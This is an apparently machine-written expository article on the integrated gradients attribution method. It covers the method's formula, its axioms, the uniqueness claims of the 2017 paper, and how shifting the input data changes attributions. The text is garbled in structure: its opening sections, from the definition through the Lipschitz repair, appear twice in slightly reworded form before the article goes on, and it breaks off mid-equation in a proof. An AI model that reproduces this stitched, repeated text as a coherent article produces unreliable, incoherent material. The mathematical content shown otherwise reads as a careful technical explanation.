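# What the axioms of integrated gradients do not guarantee

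## What is integrated gradients, and which axioms does it satisfy?

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, an entry in a medical record) a number representing that feature's share of the network's output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed the method together with a short list of axioms, which are properties that a reasonable way of dividing the output among features should have, and argued that these axioms single the method out. Most of the axioms are hard to object to, but judging how much they guarantee requires stating them and the method in full.

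### Attribution and saturation

Feature attribution is the task of splitting one output of a network among its input features. Here the network computes a function F from n features to a single number, such as the probability that a photograph shows a camera. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat this as a narrow problem within explanation, where the result is only a vector of real numbers, one attribution per feature. If an attribution is positive, the feature is credited with raising the output; if it is negative, with lowering it.

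People want these numbers mostly for debugging. Sundararajan and colleagues computed them for a network that reads a question and predicts the type of answer it needs. The words "how many" received high attributions when the network predicted a numeric answer, as they should. The attributions also showed that the word "charles" was an undesirable trigger for yes/no answers.

A linear model's output is a sum of coefficients times feature values, so each product is an obvious candidate for that feature's share of the output. A deep network has no fixed coefficients, so the natural substitute is the gradient, the list of slopes $\partial F/\partial x_i$. Each slope measures how fast the output changes when feature i moves slightly from its current value.

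But a slope describes a function only near the input. For example, the one-feature network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0, rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, which is called saturation. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives no credit to the only feature, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

Deleting features one at a time can miss features that matter. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network with two inputs whose output rises with their sum until the sum reaches 1, then stays constant. When both inputs equal 1, the gradient with respect to each is zero. Setting either input to 0 doesn't change the output either, because the other input keeps the sum at 1.

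Saturation also occurs in large networks, not just in toy functions like these. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, the forerunner of the 2017 paper, looked for it in Inception, a 22-layer image classifier. They took thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and scaled the brightness of each from zero up to its actual level while tracking the score of the winning label. The score flattened for every photograph, and for most of them at about a fifth of full brightness. The raw scores flattened too, as did the activity in the intermediate layers, so the flattening was not due only to the final step, which squashes raw scores into probabilities. They guessed that a gradient goes flat only after the network has learned the feature well, which would make the problem worst where the network performs best.

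One of their photographs shows a reflex camera, which Inception labelled correctly with a score of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out those regions, the score rose slightly to 0.9966, so the classification did not need the pixels with the largest gradients.

### The formula

Since the slopes are informative at low brightness and nearly zero at full brightness, the remedy is to collect them along the whole way up. Integrated gradients needs a reference input x′, the baseline, from which to start. For images Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image. The attribution of feature i is then

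$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of feature i in the input and $x'_i$ is its value in the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The partial derivative is the slope of F in feature i at that point, and since α covers an interval of length 1, the integral is the average slope along the line. The factor in front is the change in feature i from the baseline to the input. Multiplying the average slope by this change gives an amount of output, so the attributions have the same units as the prediction. A feature with the same value in the baseline and the input gets an attribution of zero.

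For the saturated function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the moving point is 2α. The slope is 1 until α = 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance from baseline to input, which is 2, gives an attribution of 1, the entire rise in the output. For the two-input network, with a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets an attribution of 1/2.

In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points on the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate it to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a machine translation system. Each step requires one gradient, which any deep learning library can compute, and the network doesn't need to be changed.

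The straight line is only one way to get from x′ to x. Let γ be any smooth path with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x, and write $\gamma_i$ for its i-th coordinate. The general formula is

$$A^{\gamma}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

The new factor $d\gamma_i/d\alpha$ is the rate at which feature i changes as α increases. On the straight line this rate is constant and equal to $x_i - x'_i$, so it can be taken outside the integral, which gives the formula for integrated gradients. Any method of this form is called a path method. A path is monotone if no feature reverses direction along it. The formal definition in the 2017 paper omits this condition, but Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) observe in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the 2017 paper's text and illustrations assume monotone paths throughout.

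All of this mathematics was known before 2017. Economists had long studied how to divide the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands. If F is the cost as a function of the demands, and the baseline is zero demand from everyone, the integrated gradients formula gives each participant's bill under a rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. The axioms also come from research on cost sharing.

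### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms, which state what any acceptable attribution method must do, because every empirical test they could think of was flawed. They had considered altering the pixels with the highest attributions and measuring how far the score falls. But an altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score might fall for that reason alone. With each test, they could not tell whether a strange result came from the altered data, a badly behaved network or a bad attribution method.

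An attribution method satisfies *implementation invariance* if it gives the same attributions to any two networks that produce the same output for every input, even if their internal wiring differs. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom because its formula depends on the network only through the function F and its gradients, which two such networks share.

*Linearity* requires that if a model outputs aF + bG, where F and G are other models, its attributions equal a times those for F plus b times those for G. Someone who averages the predictions of two networks can therefore average their attributions. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom because differentiation and integration both preserve weighted sums.

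The *dummy* axiom, called sensitivity(b) in the 2017 paper, requires a feature to get zero attribution if the function does not depend on it. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom because the slope with respect to such a feature is zero everywhere, so its integral is also zero.

*Completeness* requires the attributions to add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n A_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

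Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, credit completeness with giving meaning to both the size and the sign of an attribution. The size is how much of the change in output is assigned to the feature, and the sign shows whether that contribution raises or lowers the output. If the baseline output is close to zero, as it is for Inception with a black image, the attributions add up to approximately the prediction.

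The proof takes a few lines and works for any smooth path. Follow the output F(γ(α)) as the point moves from baseline to input. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the sum of the contributions of the individual features:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big) = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}.$$

Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 gives F(γ(1)) − F(γ(0)) on the left, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, which is F(x) − F(x′). On the right, each term of the sum becomes the path attribution of one feature, so the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). This is the gradient theorem, also called the fundamental theorem for line integrals. It says that the integral of a gradient along a curve depends only on the curve's endpoints, so the choice of path can affect only how the total is divided among the features.

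The proof does not yet cover most real networks, because they are not differentiable everywhere. A ReLU, for example, has no defined slope at zero. The 2017 paper therefore assumes only that F is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that this assumption is too weak. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, which rises continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. Integrating its slope gives 0, but the function actually rises by 1.

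Their repair places two conditions on the function. First, it must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed constant times the change in the input. This rules out the staircase but still allows common deep networks. Second, the function must be differentiable at almost every point *of the path*, which can fail. For F = max(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the straight line runs along the kink, where the partial derivatives do not exist, so integrated gradients is undefined. A user is unlikely to land on such a line by chance, so I would treat this as a technical condition rather than an objection.

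## What is integrated gradients, and which axioms does it satisfy?

Integrated gradients explains a single prediction of a neural network by giving each input feature (a pixel, a word, an entry in a medical record) a number for its share of the network's output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, along with a short list of axioms, which are properties that a reasonable way of dividing up an output should have. They also argued that the axioms single out integrated gradients. Most of the axioms are hard to object to, but judging how much they establish requires a close look at the formula and at each axiom.

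### Attribution and saturation

Suppose a network computes a function F from n input features to one number, such as the probability that a photograph shows a camera. Feature attribution splits one such output among the features. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat this as a narrow problem within explanation, one that typically produces a vector of real numbers, with one number per feature. Each number, called an attribution, is positive if it credits the feature with raising the output and negative if it credits the feature with lowering it.

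These numbers can help debug a network. Sundararajan and colleagues computed them for a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The words "how many" received high attributions when the network predicted a numeric answer, as hoped. They also found that the word "charles" was an undesirable trigger for yes/no answers.

Attribution is easy for a linear model because the output is a sum of coefficients times feature values, and each product is an obvious candidate for that feature's share. A deep network has no fixed coefficients, so the natural substitute is the gradient, the list of slopes $\partial F/\partial x_i$. Each slope measures how fast the output changes when feature i moves slightly from its current value.

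However, a slope describes the function only very close to the input. For example, suppose a network with one feature computes $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU(z), a standard component of neural networks, is the larger of z and 0. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, which is called saturation. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so an attribution based on the gradient gives the only feature no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

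Deleting features one at a time does not necessarily help. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network with two inputs whose output rises with their sum until the sum reaches 1, then stays constant. When both inputs equal 1, the slope with respect to each is zero. Setting either input to 0 also leaves the output unchanged, because the other input keeps the sum at 1.

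These are toy functions, but saturation also occurs in large networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, a forerunner of the paper with the axioms, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) looked for it in Inception, a 22-layer image classifier. They took thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and scaled the brightness of each from zero to its actual level while tracking the score of the winning label. The score flattened for every photograph, for most of them at about a fifth of full brightness. The network's final step, which squashes raw scores into probabilities, doesn't fully explain this, because the raw scores and the activity in the intermediate layers flattened too. They guessed that the gradient of an important feature becomes small only after the network has learned that feature well.

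One of their photographs shows a reflex camera, which Inception labelled correctly with a score of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of or above the camera. When they blacked out those regions, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the classification did not require the pixels with the largest gradients.

### The formula

Since the slopes are large at low brightness and nearly zero at full brightness, the remedy is to collect them along the whole way up. Integrated gradients needs a reference input x′, the baseline, from which to start. For an image this could be a black image of the same size. The attribution of feature i is then

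$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of feature i in the input and $x'_i$ is its value in the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The partial derivative is the slope of F in feature i at that point, and the integral is the average slope along the line because α covers an interval of length 1. The factor in front is the change in feature i from the baseline to the input. Multiplying the average slope by this change gives an attribution in the same units as the prediction. A feature with the same value in the baseline and the input gets an attribution of zero.

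For the saturated function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the moving point is 2α. The slope is 1 until α = 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the entire rise in the output. For the two-input network with baseline (0, 0), each input gets an attribution of 1/2.

In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points on the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a machine translation system. Each step requires one gradient, which standard deep learning libraries can compute, and the method requires no changes to the network.

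The straight line is only one way to get from x′ to x. Let γ be any smooth path with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x, and write $\gamma_i$ for its i-th coordinate. The general formula is

$$A^{\gamma}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

The new factor $d\gamma_i/d\alpha$ is the rate at which feature i changes as $\alpha$ increases. On the straight line this rate is constant and equal to $x_i - x'_i$, so it can be taken outside the integral, which gives the formula for integrated gradients. Any method of this form is a path method. A path is monotone if no feature reverses direction along it. The formal definition of path methods from 2017 omits this condition, but Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, conclude from the surrounding text and illustrations that it was intended.

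The integrated gradients formula predates its use in machine learning. Economists study how to divide the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands. If F is the cost as a function of the demands, and the baseline is zero demand from everyone, the formula gives each participant's share of the cost under a rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Several of the axioms also come from the cost-sharing literature.

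### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms, requirements that any acceptable attribution method must meet, because they distrusted the available tests. The obvious test is to alter the pixels with the highest attributions and measure how far the score falls. But the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score might fall for that reason alone. A strange result could come from the altered data, a badly behaved network or a bad attribution method, and they could not think of a test that distinguished these causes.

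An attribution method satisfies *implementation invariance* if it always gives the same attributions to two networks that produce the same output for every input, even when their internal wiring differs. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom because the only thing its formula takes from the network is the slopes of F, which don't depend on the wiring.

*Linearity* requires that if a model outputs a weighted sum aF + bG of two other models, its attributions are a times those for F plus b times those for G. For example, if a model averages the predictions of two networks, its attributions are the average of theirs. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom because differentiation and integration are both linear.

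*Dummy*, called sensitivity(b) in the original list, requires that a feature get zero attribution if the function does not depend on it. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom because the slope for such a feature is zero everywhere, so its integral is also zero.

*Completeness* requires the attributions to add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n A_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

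Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, credit completeness with giving meaning to both the size and the sign of an attribution. The size is the portion of the change in output, from the baseline to the input, that goes to the feature, and the sign shows whether that portion is an increase or a decrease. If the baseline output is close to zero, as it is for Inception and a black image, the attributions add up to very nearly the prediction.

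The proof takes a few lines and works for any smooth path. Follow the output F(γ(α)) as the point moves from baseline to input. By the chain rule, its rate of change is a sum with one term per feature:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big) = \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}.$$

When we integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1, the left side becomes F(γ(1)) − F(γ(0)) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, which is F(x) − F(x′). The right side becomes the sum of the features' path attributions. This result is the fundamental theorem for line integrals: the integral of a gradient along a curve depends only on the curve's endpoints. The path therefore affects only how the total is divided among the features.

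Many real networks use ReLUs, whose slope is undefined at zero, so they are not differentiable everywhere and the proof does not yet cover them. In their version of the theorem, Sundararajan and colleagues assume only that F is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this assumption is too weak. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a function that climbs continuously from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero at almost every point. Integrating its slope gives 0, not the actual rise of 1.

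Their fix requires two conditions. The function must be Lipschitz continuous, which means that the output can change by at most a fixed constant times the change in the input. This excludes the staircase but still allows common deep networks. The function must also be differentiable at almost every point *of the path*, which may not hold. For F = max(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the straight line between them runs along the kink, where the partial derivatives do not exist, so integrated gradients is undefined.

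A product behaves better. Take F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ with the same baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). On the straight line both coordinates equal α. The slope of F in x₁ is x₂, which is α at that point, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1 - 0)\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and the calculation for x₂ is identical. The attributions are (0.5, 0.5). They add up to 1, and F(1, 1) − F(0, 0) = 1 − 0 = 1, as completeness requires. The plain gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 1), which adds up to 2, twice as much output as there was to share.

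*Sensitivity(a)* requires that if the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and their outputs differ, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient fails this axiom on the saturated function above. Integrated gradients satisfies it because every other feature has the same value in the input and the baseline and so gets zero attribution. By completeness, the feature that changed must then receive the whole difference in output.

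Completeness implies sensitivity(a) for integrated gradients and for monotone path methods, but not for attribution methods in general. Sundararajan and colleagues stated the implication without this restriction, and Lundstrom and colleagues corrected it. For example, a rule that always assigns the entire difference in output to feature 1 is complete, but it violates sensitivity(a) when changing only feature 2 changes the output.

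*Symmetry preservation* requires two symmetric features to receive equal attributions if they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Two features are symmetric for F if swapping their values never changes the output, as with x₁ and x₂ in the product. Integrated gradients satisfies this axiom because two such features stay equal along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Wherever they are equal, F has the same slope in both, so the two integrals are equal.

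A curved path can break symmetry. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this for the product x₁x₂ by drawing the path inside the unit square, from the bottom left corner to the top right. The attribution of x₁ is the area under the path, and the attribution of x₂ is the area above it. The two areas always add up to 1, so completeness holds for any path. But if the path is the curve x₁ = t, x₂ = t², the area under it is 1/3 and the area above it is 2/3. The feature x₂ then gets twice as much attribution as x₁, even though the two play identical roles in the function and have identical values at both ends of the path.

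### What the 2017 paper claimed

Sundararajan and colleagues used these axioms to make three claims. The argument that integrated gradients is more than one sensible method among many depends on those claims.

They claimed, to begin with, that the common alternatives each violate an axiom. Most of these alternatives send the output score backward through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the input features. Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two methods of this kind for images, fail sensitivity(a) according to the paper. Its example is the network

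$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

With x₁ fixed at 3, the output falls steadily as x₂ rises from 0 to 2. Both methods still give x₂ zero attribution for every input, because they discard negative signals when propagating back through a ReLU, and the signal sent back toward x₂ is always negative.

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, and layer-wise relevance propagation, a close relative, avoid the saturation problem by working with finite changes in place of slopes. The charge against them is that they fail implementation invariance. The paper compares f with a second network,

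$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The two networks compute the same function, because both output 0 when x₁ is below 1 and their inner expressions are equal otherwise. As the input moves from the baseline (0, 0) to (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1, and integrated gradients gives both networks the attributions (1.5, −0.5).

The Rescale rule, one version of DeepLIFT, multiplies contributions at each ReLU by the change in its output divided by the change in its input. In f, the input of the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 and its output goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1/2. The change of 3 in x₁ becomes a contribution of 1.5, and x₂ gets −0.5. In g, the input of the ReLU around x₁ − 1 goes from −1 to 2 and its output goes from 0 to 2, so the ratio is 2/3. The outer ReLU has a ratio of 1, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets −1. Both sets of contributions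 satisfy completeness, but they differ even though f and g are the same function. According to the paper, this happens because the chain rule holds for derivatives but not, in general, for ratios of finite changes.

The paper also states that path methods are the only attribution methods that always satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. For the proof, it cites a theorem on cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004.

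Finally, the paper claims as a theorem that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. The argument generalises the example of the curved path in the unit square. If one of two features is ahead of the other on some stretch of the path, one can build a symmetric function that behaves like a product on that stretch and is constant elsewhere, and the feature that is behind receives the larger attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that a method that averages over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms, but they preferred the straight line, largely because it takes much less computation. Counterexamples to both uniqueness claims have since come from Lundstrom and colleagues and from Lerma and Lucas.

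Each axiom constrains the attributions for a given function F and baseline x′, but none determines which baseline to use. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to F(x) − F(x′) for any x′, and symmetry preservation applies only when two features have equal baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues advised choosing a baseline that has a score near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image, although they noted that an image of pure noise would also qualify.

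## Why can shifting the data change the explanation when the prediction stays the same?

People who train neural networks usually rescale the data first. The same picture can be stored with pixel brightness between 0 and 1 or between −1 and 0, and a network trained on one encoding needs only a small adjustment to make identical predictions on the other. Integrated gradients can still give different explanations for those predictions, because its attributions depend on a baseline that the user chooses, and the axioms don't specify which baseline to use.

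Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) pointed this out in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* and proposed a further axiom called input invariance. (Saliency methods mark the important parts of an input.) A method satisfies the axiom if its attributions stay the same when someone adds a constant to the data and adjusts the model to keep its predictions unchanged. The paper's tests all concern shifts like this, so *input-shift invariance* is a more exact name.

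### Shifting the data and the network together

A neuron in the first layer of a trained network $f_1$ multiplies the input features $x$ by its weights $w$ and adds a bias $b_1$, which gives $w \cdot x + b_1$. It then applies a function such as ReLU and passes the result on.

Now add the same vector m to every input in the dataset, so that x becomes z = x + m. The entries of m may differ from one feature to another, but every example gets the same m. If nobody touches the network, the neuron's sum is now off by $w \cdot m$. This is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the example, so subtracting it from the bias removes the error:

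$$b_2 = b_1 - w\cdot m, \qquad w\cdot z + b_2 = w\cdot x + w\cdot m + b_1 - w\cdot m = w\cdot x + b_1 .$$

Doing this for every neuron in the first layer, each with its own weights, gives a new network $f_2$. Its first layer has the same activations on z as the first layer of $f_1$ had on x. The later layers are unchanged, so the predictions also agree, and $f_2(z) = f_1(z - m)$. The slope of $f_2$ at x + m therefore equals the slope of $f_1$ at x. The two networks differ only in their first-layer biases, and no retraining is needed.

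The shift therefore does not change an explanation that consists of the gradient alone. Integrated gradients also uses the difference $x_i - x'_i$ and the slopes along the line from the baseline to the input. If the baseline $x'$ stays at zero while the data move, the difference changes from $x_i$ to $x_i + m_i$. The line changes too, because it starts from a different place relative to the data.

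The effect appears even in a model with two features. Let $f_1(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2$, with input (0.5, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The slopes are 2 and 1 everywhere, so the attributions are 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 1 × 1 = 1. They add up to 2, which is the model's output.

Next, subtract 1 from both features of every example, which means m = (−1, −1). The input becomes (−0.5, 0) and the matching model is

$$f_2(z_1, z_2) = 2(z_1 + 1) + (z_2 + 1) = 2z_1 + z_2 + 3 .$$

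The model for the shifted data outputs −1 + 0 + 3 = 2 at (−0.5, 0), the same as before. But with the baseline still at (0, 0), the attributions are 2 × (−0.5) = −1 for the first feature and 1 × 0 = 0 for the second. Before the shift, each feature got credit for half the output. Now the first appears to lower the output, and the second gets no credit.

The new numbers make sense once we translate the baseline back into the old units. The point (0, 0) in the shifted data is the point (1, 1) in the original data. If we explain $f_1$ at (0.5, 1) with (1, 1) as the baseline, we get 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1 and 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, exactly the attributions of the shifted model. This holds in general. Write $\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x', F)$ for the attribution of feature i, given the input, the baseline and the function. Then

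$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x + m,\; x',\; f_2) = \mathrm{IG}_i(x,\; x' - m,\; f_1).$$

Shifting the data and the model but not the baseline has the same effect as moving only the baseline in the opposite direction.

### The experiments on handwritten digits

Kindermans and colleagues demonstrated the effect on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on pixel values between 0 and 1, making ten passes through the data. They then adjusted its biases as above to make a second network for pixel values between −1 and 0. Both networks classified 98.3% of the images correctly.

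For the same digit, the two networks produced identical heatmaps with the plain gradient and with guided backpropagation. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave different heatmaps, because the shift changes the input values. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline also gave different heatmaps. Zero is black, the colour of the background, in the first encoding, but white, the colour of the strokes, in the second. In the second encoding, a fully white pixel in a digit therefore equals its baseline value and always gets an attribution of zero.

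Integrated gradients passed the test with another baseline, an image filled with the smallest pixel value in the dataset. That value is 0 in the first encoding and −1 in the second, and represents black in both. The baseline therefore shifts with the data, so the difference between input and baseline stays the same.

A baseline filled with a single value can cancel a shift in the data only if every pixel shifts by the same amount. Otherwise, part of the shift remains in the difference between input and baseline. In a second experiment, Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to every image and adjusted the biases to keep the predictions the same. The pattern then appeared in the integrated gradients heatmap for both baselines.

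The two-feature model shows the same failure. Suppose both features range from 0 to 1 and we subtract 1 from the second feature only. The input (0.5, 1) becomes (0.5, 0), and the matching model is $2z_1 + z_2 + 1$, which still outputs 2. The smallest value in the shifted data is −1, so the baseline is (−1, −1), and the attributions are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 1 × 1 = 1 instead of 1 and 1. In the original units, this baseline is (−1, 0), which is outside the data's range. Using each feature's own minimum would have given the baseline (0, −1) and the original attributions. A baseline of each feature's average also moves with the data.

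In the experiment that people tend to remember, the shift makes a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit. Kindermans and colleagues started from the heatmap they wanted, $\hat{s}$, and worked backwards to a shift for one particular image x:

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f_1/\partial x} - x ,$$

where the division is pixel by pixel. The gradient at the shifted image is the same as before, so multiplying it by x + m gives exactly $\hat{s}$. They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 at each pixel to keep the digit visible. Without this limit, the heatmap would have shown only the cat.

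The shift was designed for the gradient multiplied by the input, but the cat was also visible with integrated gradients for both baselines. In the original units, a uniform baseline for the shifted data is a uniform image minus the cat pattern. The attributions measure the change from that image to the digit, so the cat shows up in them.

PatternAttribution was the only method whose attributions stayed the same under the shift in all three experiments. Like layer-wise relevance propagation, it sends the output score backward through the network, but it estimates its reference points from the covariance of the data (how the features vary together). Adding a constant to every example doesn't change any covariance, so the reference points compensate for the shift. SmoothGrad, which averages explanations over many noisy copies of the input, did not help because the average changes whenever the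 underlying method's attributions do.

The evidence consists of heatmaps, with no measure of how far the attributions moved or how many images were affected. Such measurements are hardly needed to show that a shift can change the attributions, because that follows from the algebra. But the cat experiment provides little evidence about how often a misleading shift would arise by accident. The shift had to be computed from the network's gradients, and its size, 0.3, is almost a third of the full brightness range. Kindermans and colleagues noted that a person would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit. They were more concerned about language and audio models, where a misleading attribution may be much harder to spot.

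Kindermans and colleagues published the paper in the 2019 volume *Explainable AI*. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) listed the result among the reasons to distrust saliency methods, alongside the finding that randomizing all of a network's parameters barely changes the heatmaps some of these methods produce. The two problems differ because a heatmap that stays nearly the same after randomization can't be explaining what the network learned, while one that changes with the data encoding may be correct relative to a baseline the user did not mean to choose.

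### Why this does not violate any axiom

The experiments do not refute implementation invariance, which applies only to networks that give the same output when they receive the *same* numbers. Kindermans and colleagues wrote that their two networks have identical weights and produce the same output for all corresponding samples, which means that the outputs match when $f_1$ receives x and $f_2$ receives x + m. The outputs can differ when both networks receive the same input. In the worked example, $f_1(0.5, 1) = 2$ but $f_2(0.5, 1) = 5$.

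Completeness also holds in both cases. For $f_1$, the attributions (1, 1) add up to 2, which equals the rise in output from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the input. For $f_2$, the attributions (−1, 0) add up to −1, which equals the change in output from 3 to 2.

In fact, completeness forces the attributions to change. Suppose a complete method keeps its baseline at x′ and satisfies input-shift invariance. The attributions for the original model add up to $f_1(x) - f_1(x')$. Those for the shifted model add up to

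$$f_2(x + m) - f_2(x') = f_1(x) - f_1(x' - m).$$

If the attributions are the same for every shift m, these two totals are equal, so $f_1(x' - m) = f_1(x')$ for every m, which is true only if $f_1$ is constant. Therefore, no complete method with a fixed baseline can satisfy input-shift invariance for a non-constant model, however it divides up the output. To have both properties, a method needs a baseline that shifts with the data.

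Implementation invariance becomes relevant if we count the preprocessing as part of the model. Let g be the program that takes an original image, adds m and passes the result to $f_2$. Then $g(x) = f_2(x + m) = f_1(x)$ for every x, so g and $f_1$ are the same function of the original image. Integrated gradients gives them the same attributions for any baseline in the original units. In the example, both get (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0).

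Shifting the data is different from rewriting a network's internal parameters without changing its function. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) tests gradients with respect to those parameters under such rewrites and notes that the rewrites do not affect attributions to the inputs.

### Shifting the baseline with the data

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, repeated the experiments with a shift of 0.5 and replied that anyone who shifts the data should also shift the baseline. Tan wrote that comparing the black baseline with the zero baseline "lacks fairness" because the black baseline adapts to the data and the zero baseline doesn't. When Tan added the same uniform shift to the zero baseline, the original explanation returned.

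Cost-sharing research already had an axiom for this, called *affine scale invariance*, which Lundstrom and colleagues trace to a 1999 paper by Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin. It requires the attributions to stay the same when someone rewrites the input, the baseline and the model together in new units. Choose a feature i, a nonzero number c and any number d, and let T be the conversion that replaces $x_i$ by $c x_i + d$ and leaves the other features alone. An attribution method A satisfies affine scale invariance if

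$$A(x,\; x',\; F) = A\big(T(x),\; T(x'),\; F\circ T^{-1}\big).$$

The new model $F \circ T^{-1}$ converts its input back to the old units and then applies F. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the 2017 paper on integrated gradients, among others, has T where $T^{-1}$ should be. In the worked example, that mistake would give the model $2z_1 + z_2 - 3$, which outputs −4 at the shifted input instead of 2.

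*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that a feature's attribution should not depend on its zero point or units, so temperature should get the same attribution whether a model takes degrees Celsius or Fahrenheit. Suppose a model's output is 0.1 times the temperature in Celsius. At 20°C, with a baseline of 0°C, the temperature gets an attribution of 2. When the same model is written for Fahrenheit, its slope is 0.1/1.8, the input is 68°F and the baseline is 32°F, so the attribution is still 36 × 0.1/1.8 = 2. But if someone leaves the baseline at zero after the conversion, it becomes 0°F, or about −17.8°C, and the attribution rises to about 3.8.

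The proof for shifts is short. Let $G(z) = F(z - m)$ be the shifted model. By the chain rule, the slope of G at z is the slope of F at z − m. The straight line from the shifted baseline x′ + m to the shifted input x + m consists of the points $x' + m + \alpha(x - x')$. Therefore

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{IG}_i(x+m,\, x'+m,\, G) &= \big((x_i + m_i) - (x'_i + m_i)\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial z_i}\big(x' + m + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha \\
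&= (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha \\
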